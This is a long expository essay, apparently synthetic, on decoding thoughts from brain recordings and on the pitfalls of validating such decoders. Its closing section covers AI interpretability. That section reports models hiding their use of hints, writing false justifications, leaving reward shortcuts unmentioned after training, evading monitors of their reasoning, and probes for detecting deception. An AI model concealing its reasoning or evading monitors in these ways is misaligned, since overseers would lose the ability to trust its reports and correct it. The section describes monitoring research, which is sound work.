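*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much information behaviour carries and how much the nervous system handles. It puts behaviour at about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The estimate excludes how hard she hits the keys and when she blinks, because neither changes the text.

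The figure is low even when finger speed doesn't limit it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 11.8 bits per second, before he began to solve the cube.

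The nervous system handles far more information than a person's behaviour conveys. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Even a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as all of a person's behaviour.

The estimate of 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted their argument for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including those signals, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

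Most of the billion bits are raw sensory data, such as the brightness of each point in a scene, and nobody has a separate thought about each point. The figure is therefore not evidence that people have a vast number of thoughts they never express. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports that Elon Musk wants to connect brains directly to computers because speaking and writing are slow. Meister replies that Musk would communicate no faster that way than by telephone.

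But the estimates all come from what people do, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) treats the size of any such stream as an open empirical question. Zheng and Meister's comparison therefore shows that the brain holds far more information than behaviour reveals, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is thought.

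### What one measurement averages over

Every instrument has a resolution, the smallest difference in place or time that it can separate. Anything finer gets averaged together.

Functional MRI, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in brain activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (Iyer, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes scans with cubic voxels 2 mm across. Human cortex has tens of thousands of neurons per cubic millimetre, so a voxel that size averages over a few hundred thousand of them. The blood response is also slow. It peaks 4 to 6 seconds after someone sees a picture and takes 12 to 20 seconds to fade. A person speaking at 160 words a minute says 32 words in 12 seconds, so the responses to those words overlap.

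Suppose thinking of a cat activates half the neurons in a voxel, and thinking of a dog activates the other half just as strongly. The scanner gives the same reading for both thoughts, and no analysis of that voxel can distinguish them. In other voxels the two groups may be unequal, so combining many voxels helps.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, while electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Both follow changes from one millisecond to the next, but they can detect only large groups of neurons acting together. MEG locates activity better because the skull distorts magnetic fields less than electrical ones (Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues, 2026, *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*).

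Surgeons can also implant tiny electrodes in the brain, where each picks up the firing of one or a few nearby neurons. These are rough figures for all four instruments:

| Instrument | Finest detail in space | Finest detail in time | Neurons behind one measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | About 2 mm | Seconds | Hundreds of thousands |
| MEG | Millimetres to centimetres | Milliseconds | Tens of thousands or more |
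| EEG | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Tens of thousands or more |
| Implanted microelectrodes | A fraction of a millimetre | Milliseconds or less | One to a few |

Implants have the best resolution but cover only small patches of the brain. An fMRI scanner can cover the whole brain, but its signal changes so slowly that responses to the individual words in a sentence blur together.

Kwon and colleagues' MEG scanner took 1,000 readings a second from each of its 306 sensors, or 306,000 readings a second. If a person's conscious choices amount to about 10 bits each second, the main problem is finding the patterns that depend on those choices, rather than collecting enough data.

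### How a decoder learns what the signals mean

Researchers train a decoder on examples because nobody can look up what a pattern of brain activity means. Iyer and colleagues showed a man in an fMRI scanner hundreds of photographs. An image-recognition model had turned each photograph into a long list of numbers describing its content, and the decoder learned to predict those numbers from the man's brain activity.

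They then tested it on a later scan with 50 photographs not used in training. For each one, the decoder predicted the numbers from his brain activity and picked the photograph whose numbers were closest. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The decoder was right 76% of the time when the researchers processed the whole session afterwards, and 36% of the time when it was limited to about 15 seconds after each picture.

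Picking one picture out of 50 takes 5.6 bits of information. If the errors were spread evenly over the other pictures, the slower analysis supplied about 3.5 of those bits and the faster one about 1.1. The man's brain responded the same way in both cases, so the difference came from how long the researchers waited and how thoroughly they cleaned the data.

Researchers must test a decoder on recordings separate from the ones they trained it on. Brain signals drift slowly, so two recordings made a minute apart resemble each other whatever the person is thinking. Kwon and colleagues therefore trained their decoder on the first ten runs and kept the last two for checking and testing it.

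### Pictures in front of the eyes

Reconstructing a picture that someone has seen from their brain activity is harder than picking it from a list. In *Brain-IT* (2025), Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues grouped voxels that function similarly across different people's brains. Their program uses activity in these groups to predict the picture's rough layout and what it shows. An image generator then starts from the layout and uses the predicted content to produce a detailed picture, though some details may not come from the brain. Beliy and colleagues report that their reconstructions are closer to the originals than those of earlier methods.

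The decoder here reads visual perception. An observer who could see the screen would already know what the picture was, and the decoder does not reveal what the viewer thought of it. A photograph of a dog might remind one person of a childhood pet and another of a bite.

fMRI decoders have also worked on things that people only imagined. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues used fMRI to produce rough descriptions of stories that people heard and silent films that they watched. They also asked people to imagine telling one of five short stories. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, the researchers could identify the imagined story from the decoder's output. That was a striking advance on single words, but picking one story out of five takes only 2.3 bits.

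### Sentences on their way to the fingers

In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed Spanish sentences they had just read and memorised. The volunteers couldn't see what they were typing. The researchers' decoder, Brain2Qwerty, first estimated each letter from half a second of brain activity. It then corrected its estimates using the rest of the sentence and a language model of which letters usually follow each other.

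The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that, in the *Nature Neuroscience* version of the study, Meta's decoder got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG. The preprint had put the average MEG error at 32%, with individual typists ranging from 19% to 45%. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) later confirmed that keystroke rhythm could not explain the decoder's accuracy.

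Brain2Qwerty mostly reads finger movements. When it got a letter wrong, it tended to produce one from a nearby key, and its internal representations separated the keys for the left hand from those for the right. It also did worse on letters that the volunteers had mistyped. In one case a volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the decoder produced the intended sentence, "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). The language model could have made this correction as a spellchecker would, so the example doesn't show that the decoder read the intended sentence from brain activity.

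A second version recorded nine people, each for much longer. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version got 39% of words wrong on average. For the best typist, half the sentences had at most one wrong word. The 39% average is better than it may look beside the earlier 29%, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. If each letter of a five-letter word had an independent 10% chance of error, 41% of such words would be wrong.

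A camera pointed at the keyboard would have recovered these sentences more accurately than the decoder did. Brain recordings are much more useful when a person intends to move but can't. Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that turns attempted typing into text. The decoder could recover the intended keystrokes even though an observer watching the person's hands might learn nothing.

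### Inner speech with implants

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tried to read words that people said only to themselves. The four participants had severely impaired speech from a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. All four had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement.

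Imagined words produced much the same patterns there as words the participants tried to say, only weaker. A decoder choosing among seven words identified one participant's imagined words 72.6% of the time and attempted words 97.9% of the time, compared with 14.3% expected by chance.

The researchers then asked three participants to say whole sentences silently while a decoder wrote them down. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, which they tested with two of the participants, it got 26% to 54% wrong. These results are impressive for silent speech, but the researchers chose the sentences and cued the participants to say them.

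Kunz and colleagues tested whether they could detect inner speech that nobody had asked for. They had one participant memorise three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. While the participant waited to move, a decoder could distinguish sequences that differed by a single arrow. It failed when the participant had only one arrow to remember or had to reproduce a line drawing instead. In the three-arrow task, the participant was probably silently repeating something like "up, right, up". The signal grew stronger when the researchers told the participant to remember the arrows in words rather than as a picture. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect.

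Two participants also counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words. The researchers restricted the decoder's output to numbers, which tended to rise during each trial. If the decoder had followed a silent count perfectly, each number would have been one higher than the last. The average increase was 0.48 for one participant and 0.33 for the other, so the decoder could detect the counting but not follow it reliably.

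Kunz and colleagues came closest to studying free thought when they asked participants to think about, for example, a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words after such prompts than when participants tried to clear their minds, which suggests it picked up some inner speech. But most of its sentences were "largely gibberish", with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish the phrases because they could not tell whether they represented what the participants had been thinking.

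The output may have been gibberish because spontaneous inner speech is too weak or too fragmentary for a decoder trained on whole sentences, or because some participants remembered the film as pictures and sounds. The truth condition would have been a problem even for a fluent sentence, because nobody could have checked whether it was right without asking the participant.

### Silent words without surgery

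Reading inner speech from outside the skull is much harder. Kwon and colleagues recorded 12,000 trials in which one man looked at a digit and imagined saying its name three times. A simple decoder identified the digit 22.6% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If its errors were spread evenly, it supplied about 0.1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. Some of that information may have come from seeing the digit, which was on the screen while he imagined saying it.

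An earlier experiment by Csaky and colleagues, described in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026), gives good reason for this suspicion. They recorded brain activity while someone silently read or imagined five words. Their decoders identified the words 30% to 40% of the time during reading, against a chance level of 20%, but did no better than chance with imagined words. The successes depended mostly on activity in the visual cortex about 150 milliseconds after a word appeared, so the decoders may have been recognising the word's shape.

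Marquardt and colleagues tried to reduce this problem. One person read Sherlock Holmes stories one word at a time while wearing 19 EEG electrodes. Each word appeared in a random colour, size and spacing, and in one of 37 fonts. A decoder learned to match the EEG signals with a language model's representation of each word. When it chose from the words in a set of 512 recordings, its ten best guesses included the correct word reliably more often than chance, even for fairly rare words. Removing the electrodes nearest the visual areas reduced its success with individual words by about a third, so word shapes probably didn't account for all of the decoder's success.

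The researchers chose reading because they knew which word was on the screen at every moment. To train a decoder on spontaneous thought, they would need recordings paired with an exact transcript of what the person was thinking, and they could not produce that transcript without a device that could already decode thoughts.

Asking people to report their thoughts doesn't establish precisely when the thoughts occurred. If a woman says she has just thought "I like bananas", the thought may have come 400 or 1,500 milliseconds before she spoke, and the useful brain signals change within tens of milliseconds. Telling her when to think it fixes the timing, but then the recording includes her response to the cue. She may also get bored and think about something else, and the data wouldn't show it.

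This is a serious difficulty for the fourth view, because a better scanner wouldn't remove it. Researchers could record every neuron in a person's brain and still not know which patterns went with which thoughts. The most promising way around this is to train a decoder on something observable and apply it to something hidden. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder only on attempted speech, and it could read imagined sentences better than chance. They could check the result because they had chosen the sentences. To check a decoded spontaneous thought, they would again need the person to say what it was.

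### What the target has to contribute

The amount of training data needed from each person depends on what the decoder is meant to read:

| What the decoder read | Instrument | Training recordings from the target |
|---|---|---|
| A seen photograph (Iyer and colleagues) | fMRI | About 1 hour, plus scans of seven other people |
| A typed sentence (Zhang and colleagues) | MEG | About 10 hours |
| A cued silent sentence (Kunz and colleagues) | Implants | Up to 1 hour of inner speech, plus earlier attempted speech |
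| A word being read (Marquardt and colleagues) | EEG | About 49 hours, including the recordings used for testing |

The need for training scans from each person has shrunk most for decoding pictures that the person is looking at. Beliy and colleagues used one hour of scans from a new person to match earlier methods that used 40 hours. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) proposes a method for people who have provided no training scans. A decoder can learn from other people's scans because visual areas respond to pictures in similar enough ways from person to person.

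Decoders that read language from outside the skull still improve with more data. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025), d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues combined recordings of 723 people reading or hearing five million words, and performance was still rising as they added data. Marquardt and colleagues cite an experiment in which someone read aloud for 175 hours while wearing EEG electrodes. A decoder picked the right segment of speech out of 512 almost half the time, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers cut the data to about three hours.

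The target also has to cooperate. Iyer and colleagues' participant had to keep his eyes on a red dot, and Kwon and colleagues' had to stay as still as possible in a magnetically shielded room. Either could have ruined the recording by moving his head or thinking about something else. Even with a decoder for memories, these methods could not reveal where an unwilling person had been at a particular time.

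Implants need less cooperation once they are in place. A decoder trained on a person's attempted speech to help her communicate can also partly read her inner speech. It might pick up a word she considered and rejected, or one she was only reading. Jiang argues that she has communicated a decoded word only when she recognises and confirms it. An observer who wants her private thoughts would not wait for her to confirm them, but he would then have to work out whether a decoded word reflected something she believed or had just crossed her mind.

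Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to protect users' private thoughts. They trained a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and they built an inner-speech decoder that the user could lock and unlock by silently saying a keyword. Both worked well, but they protect the user only if whoever controls the decoder leaves them switched on.

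## How much of a decoded image or sentence comes from the brain

Some decoders pass what they extract from a brain recording to a generator, a program trained on pictures or text to produce realistic new examples. The generator fills any gaps in the signal with whatever is typical. If the signal indicates only "large animal, outdoors", an image generator can still produce a sharp picture of a giraffe, and a viewer can't tell which parts of it came from the brain.

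Modern image generators have made a realistic picture weaker evidence that a decoder works. Suppose one reconstruction in five is faithful to what the person saw, and the faithful ones always look realistic. If only 5% of the unfaithful ones look realistic, a realistic picture has an 83% chance of being faithful. If a modern generator makes 95% of the unfaithful ones look realistic, that chance falls to 21%, barely above the 20% for all reconstructions. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning to explain why AI-generated reconstructions fool people, including researchers.

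### Fourteen thousand voxels in fifty numbers

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much of an fMRI recording three decoders needed. Two of them reconstructed photographs that people were looking at, and the third was Tang and Huth's story decoder. For a picture decoder called Brain-Diffuser, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take the activity of about 14,000 voxels in the visual areas.
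2. Train a program to squeeze that activity into a short list of numbers, keeping whatever helps most with the reconstruction.
3. Reconstruct the photograph from the short list alone and score it against the original.
4. Repeat with random numbers in place of the brain activity, which gives the lowest score to expect.
5. Feed the generator the true features of the photograph, which gives the highest score it can reach.

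With a list of 50 numbers, the decoder kept most of its original performance:

| What the score compares | Performance kept with 50 numbers | Score with random input | Score with perfect input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall visual similarity (DreamSim) | 75% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Content (CLIP) | 95% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Local structure (SSIM) | 100% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Individual pixels (correlation) | 89% | 0.05 | 0.70 |

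The last two columns show how misleading a score can be on its own. A CLIP score of 0.68 is only halfway between the scores for random and perfect input. On local structure, even perfect input scores only 0.30, so a low score may be due to the generator.

Fifty numbers can still hold a lot of information. If each were either high or low, independently of the rest, they could distinguish 2⁵⁰ pictures. The 50 numbers in the experiment overlapped, and about 16 independent dimensions accounted for nearly all their variation, but even 16 high-or-low values could distinguish 65,536 pictures. The result therefore means that the rest of the recording hardly affected the picture and that the generator supplied many of the details, not that the brain contributed little. Mayo and colleagues point out that reconstructions can improve because the generator is better, even if nobody has learned to extract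 more from the brain.

The story decoder did much worse. Its scores were so close to those for random input that compressing the recording could barely lower them. In one test passage, a speaker who has recently moved to a neighbourhood in Florida talks about college and envies a friend who washes dogs for a living. From one participant's full recording, the decoder wrote about a university, a move to another state and a woman with a psychology degree. When the researchers reduced the recording to a single number, the decoder wrote just as fluently about someone crying in a bathroom. The full recording had evidently helped with the topic, but the original passage doesn't mention a psychology degree.

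### Convincing pictures from scrambled recordings

Shirakawa and colleagues tested Brain-Diffuser and a similar decoder by Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto on a dataset whose test photographs showed kinds of object that were absent from the training set. Both decoders had earlier produced impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a collection of scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. On the second dataset, they still produced realistic pictures, but these were much less like the originals. They produced realistic pictures even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape.

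An older method worked on both datasets. The laboratory that made the criticism had developed that method and collected the second dataset, so it was not neutral. Its next test, however, did not depend on that method or the second dataset.

The researchers shuffled each voxel's readings in the test recordings separately across the photographs, which removed any link between a recording and what the person had seen. They then generated five pictures from each scrambled recording and kept the one most like the true photograph, as Takagi and Nishimoto had done with real recordings, and some of the pictures they kept looked convincing.

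This was possible because the photographs in NSD fall into only about 40 groups, each describable by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and the same groups appear in training and testing. If each attempt picked one of 40 equally common subjects at random, at least one of five attempts would match the photograph's subject 12% of the time. With about 1,000 test photographs, that would give about 120 matches, more than enough for a figure in a paper.

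To test whether the decoders could recognise a new kind of image, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training set, such as all the skiing photographs. The decoders' predictions for images in the removed group then shifted towards other groups, and for many groups the decoders never identified the correct one. The researchers concluded that these methods mostly select a category from the training data, and the generator fills in the rest.

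The mathematics of a standard linear decoder explains why it struggles with new subjects. It describes a picture by a list of features, *y*, and every prediction it makes is a weighted sum of the features of its *n* training pictures:

prediction = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

The recording determines only the weights, *m*. For example, a decoder might have two features, redness and roundness, and two training pictures, a red circle (1, 1) and a blue square (0, 0). It can output only weighted sums of these, which all have equal redness and roundness. If someone looks at a red square (1, 0), the decoder's closest possible output is (0.5, 0.5), however good the scanner is.

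Real decoders have far more features than training pictures, so they face the same restriction. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) shows that a decoder can avoid it by predicting each feature from its own small selection of voxels, provided that each feature depends on only a few. More varied training pictures also help. In the example, adding one red square would be enough.

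### Recognising the subject or the picture

Researchers often report how well people or programs can match a reconstruction to the right original when the alternative is another picture from the test set. Suppose the test pictures fall into *k* equally common categories, and that a decoder gets the category right but nothing else. Shirakawa and colleagues show that its expected accuracy is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

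where *q* is the accuracy when the two pictures belong to different categories. If *q* is 1, the decoder scores 75% with two categories, 95% with ten and 98.75% with 40. *MindEye2* (2024) reports 97.82% on a test of this kind with NSD photographs. On its own, this figure can't show that the decoder recovered anything beyond the subject.

A harder test of an earlier version gives better evidence. In *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023), a decoder picked the exact photograph out of 982 in 93.2% of cases for one participant, even though the set included over a dozen photographs of zebras. A decoder that recognised only which of 40 subjects the photograph showed would be right about 4% of the time. The test involved no image generator, so the brain recordings must contain detailed information about particular photographs. A generator may still fail to use that information. When Shirakawa and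 colleagues gave the two criticised decoders' generators a photograph's true features, the generators returned pictures with similar content that looked noticeably different.

*MIRAGE* (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) answers part of the criticism. Human raters compared the true picture with two reconstructions, one from the matching recording and one from a recording of the same person responding to something else. The same generator made both, so its ability to produce realistic pictures favoured neither. For pictures that participants had seen, the raters chose the reconstruction from the matching recording 84.22% of the time. The reconstructions also remained recognisable when the researchers reduced the generator's influence almost to zero.

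MIRAGE generates 16 candidate images and keeps the one that best matches features decoded from the brain, without access to the target image. It is still biased towards its training set. It reconstructs surfers, which are common in NSD, better than birds, and it tends to add seemingly random objects to simple shapes.

### Sentences written from noise

Language models can hide a lack of signal even more easily, because each word in a sentence helps to predict the next. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) found that several decoders scored about the same on random noise as on EEG recordings. Researchers had tested such decoders with "teacher forcing", which supplies the correct previous words each time the decoder predicts the next one, and this at least tripled their scores. Without it, the decoders often began with "He was...", whatever the person had been reading.

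*The Capacity of Thought* (2026) describes a similar failure with fMRI. Its decoder picked the right text from 100 candidates 42% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about zero when the researchers removed the preceding text, so the language model had been predicting the answer from context.

Some newer systems pass tests that older ones failed. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) gave its decoder noise and got gibberish, as it should have, while an earlier type of model scored the same on noise as on real EEG. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* found that as researchers combined more MEG recordings, its decoder worked best with less weight on the language model. One would expect this if the recordings supplied evidence about the words.

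### From seen pictures to imagined ones

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, review attempts to reconstruct pictures that people only imagine. In the main benchmark, participants memorised a letter for each of 18 pictures and concepts, then saw only the letter in the scanner and imagined what it stood for. The decoders had learned entirely from photographs that the participants had seen. Human raters chose between two reconstructions, so chance level was 50%:

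| Decoder | Seen | Imagined | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% | 5.9 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% | 6.2 |
| Older method (iCNN) | 74.5% | 66.2% | 8.4 |
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% | 11.3 |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% | 26.1 |

The two columns cover slightly different material, because the imagined average includes concepts such as "mammal", which had no comparable seen picture. Without those concepts, the drops range from 4.7 to 25.5 points, so the conclusion is much the same. MindEye2 was the best of the five decoders on complex scenes that people had seen, but the worst when people imagined the same scenes. Kneeland and colleagues suspect that complicated decoders overfit to the strong signals of vision and then fail on the weaker signals of imagination.

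All the figures combine several attempts to imagine the same thing, and they come from only four participants. The participants imagined pictures they had memorised, so the researchers had originals to compare with the reconstructions. If someone imagines a banana of her own invention, researchers can only compare the reconstruction with a picture of another banana, and a poor match might mean only that she imagined a greener one. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking people to imagine new combinations, such as a red circle above a blue square, because researchers could then draw the correct picture without showing it to anyone. None of the studies they reviewed had done this.

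Reconstructions of imagined pictures can also be made to look more accurate than they are. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a widely publicised study by Naoko Koide-Majima and colleagues. That study's main figures showed results from a single participant, and other participants' results were noticeably worse. Its scoring was also circular, because the program adjusted each picture until certain features matched those decoded from the brain, and the study then judged the picture by the same features. When Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this with one set of features, accuracy was about 75% when measured by those features but close to the chance level of 50% when measured by pixel correlation.

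A decoder may also find content that the person doesn't experience. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will. Researchers used activity in the participants' visual cortex to decode what they were trying to imagine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated pictures of what someone imagined are unsuitable as evidence of memory or intent.

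### Recording everything without understanding it

A decoder can pass every test without its makers knowing how the brain produces the thought. Jonas and Kording (2017) explored this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip from an early Atari games console, as if they didn't know how it worked. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up three games.

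Removing transistors one at a time showed that some were necessary for only one game. One that a neuroscientist might have called the Donkey Kong transistor would have been part of a simple circuit for something like adding numbers. The activity of a few other transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none had a direct role in setting it. Analyzing all the transistors together revealed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. None of these results came close to the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn.

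A decoder could make good use of the transistors whose activity tracks brightness even if no one knew why the two were linked. Jonas and Kording think the link probably reflects different stages of the game. If so, a decoder trained on one game might fail on another, and its makers could not predict when.

The study is evidence against the idea that better instruments alone will explain the mind, since the researchers already had a perfect recording. It doesn't show that brains are beyond understanding, because the researchers tried only a limited set of methods on three games, and they accept that a brain differs greatly from a chip. Knowing the chip's complete wiring had also made it possible to simulate it, so predicting its behavior was easier than explaining it.

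### What to ask of a claim to have read a thought

The most useful check is to run the finished decoder on the wrong recording and see how much worse it does. Random noise is enough for a first test, but it should last as long as the real recordings. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) explains that a decoder can beat chance on noise if the length of the recording reveals the answer. A real recording from another trial is a stricter test because it contains actual brain activity, but from a different thought.

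Suppose a decoder picks the right picture from two 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. It scores 55% when given brain recordings from unrelated pictures, and 77% when given recordings from different pictures of the same kind, such as another dog. Of its 30 points above chance, 25 require a recording from the right kind of picture, and only three of those require a recording from the exact picture. The decoder can detect that someone saw a dog but reveals almost nothing about which dog. Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, though nobody has yet validated it on independent data.

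Other checks address the particular ways in which decoders have misled people:

| Check | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| Test on kinds of thing that were absent from training | A decoder that only chooses among familiar answers |
| Withhold the correct earlier words | A language model continuing someone else's sentence |
| Fix the number of attempts and the rule for choosing examples in advance | Lucky results picked from many |
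| Score with a measure that the decoder wasn't built to maximise | Circular scoring |
| Give the generator the true features | A generator that couldn't produce the right picture anyway |

The test also has to match what is claimed for the decoder. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a decoder's text may be a choice from a list, a word-for-word transcript or an attempt at the general meaning. A high score at choosing from a list doesn't show that the decoder can produce a transcript or recover the general meaning.

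Few studies report all of this. Zhang and colleagues reviewed ten studies of imagined pictures and found that only one fully reported a test with mismatched or random data. None reported giving its generator the true features or measuring how much the training and test pictures overlapped, although researchers could do both without scanning anyone again.

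## What full access to an AI system's internal states reveals

When a brain decoder fails, its makers can rarely tell whether the scanner failed to record the thought or they misread the recording. Researchers studying an AI system can rule out an incomplete recording. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in a series of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all these numbers, called activations. They can also rerun the model on the same text, or change one activation and see what difference it makes.

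Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that researchers often use for such experiments, has 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers per token, for a total of 655,360 per token, not counting the steps inside each layer. The activations and the model's fixed weights together determine the probability of each possible next token, so a full record includes everything that affects the output except the random draw that picks the token. The experimenter can also put two copies in the same state and test each differently, which solves the problem Moore's experimenter had with a single machine.

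Researchers with full access still have to interpret the model's internal states, which are unlabeled numbers. Whether a language model has beliefs or goals as a person does is a separate question. Researchers mostly ask narrower questions whose answers they can check, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this text is evidence of how the model reached its answer. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. It can therefore take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down and read it back, as a person does when multiplying two long numbers on paper. Long reasoning must pass through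 the text, although a human reader may not understand it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. But the argument from the transformer's design applies only to reasoning that takes many steps. A model can pick up a hint and change its answer in a few steps, without writing anything about it.

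*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic put hints in exam questions to test whether models would disclose using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

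Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures. The disagreement is partly about what the text is supposed to reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from what steps it took. If a model uses a hint to choose a method and then writes out the method, it has recorded its steps accurately, but a reader still won't learn why it chose that method.

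Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's safety report accompanying *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in an earlier, small training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant for the model's answers but was also applied to its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words about shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

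Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the training was working. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google now avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning.

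Models have also become better at controlling what they write. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could change their reasoning on request and took their poor results as good news for monitoring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 Thinking had managed it in only 1.7% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. In simulated tests, Astra also carried out some successful attacks without writing any reasoning.

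Models also rely less on written reasoning than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models readable are weakening. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

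In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models do better without written reasoning when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes one such change, which lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before writing each token. Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they call their measures imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would do.

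Even when a model writes down its reasoning, reading it can make violations harder to detect. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, but 51% when also given the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI has not explained the result or published the number of records. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified, much as a poker player's face seems to distract viewers from his arms.

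### Probes

Activations are harder to read than text, but a model can't omit them. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property in a model's activations. It is usually a logistic regression, the same method psychologists apply to hand movements during reaching, but its inputs are the activations at some layer instead of wrist heights. Training finds the weights that best separate labelled examples. To build a probe for deception, researchers can record activations while a model gives honest answers and while it follows an instruction to deceive.

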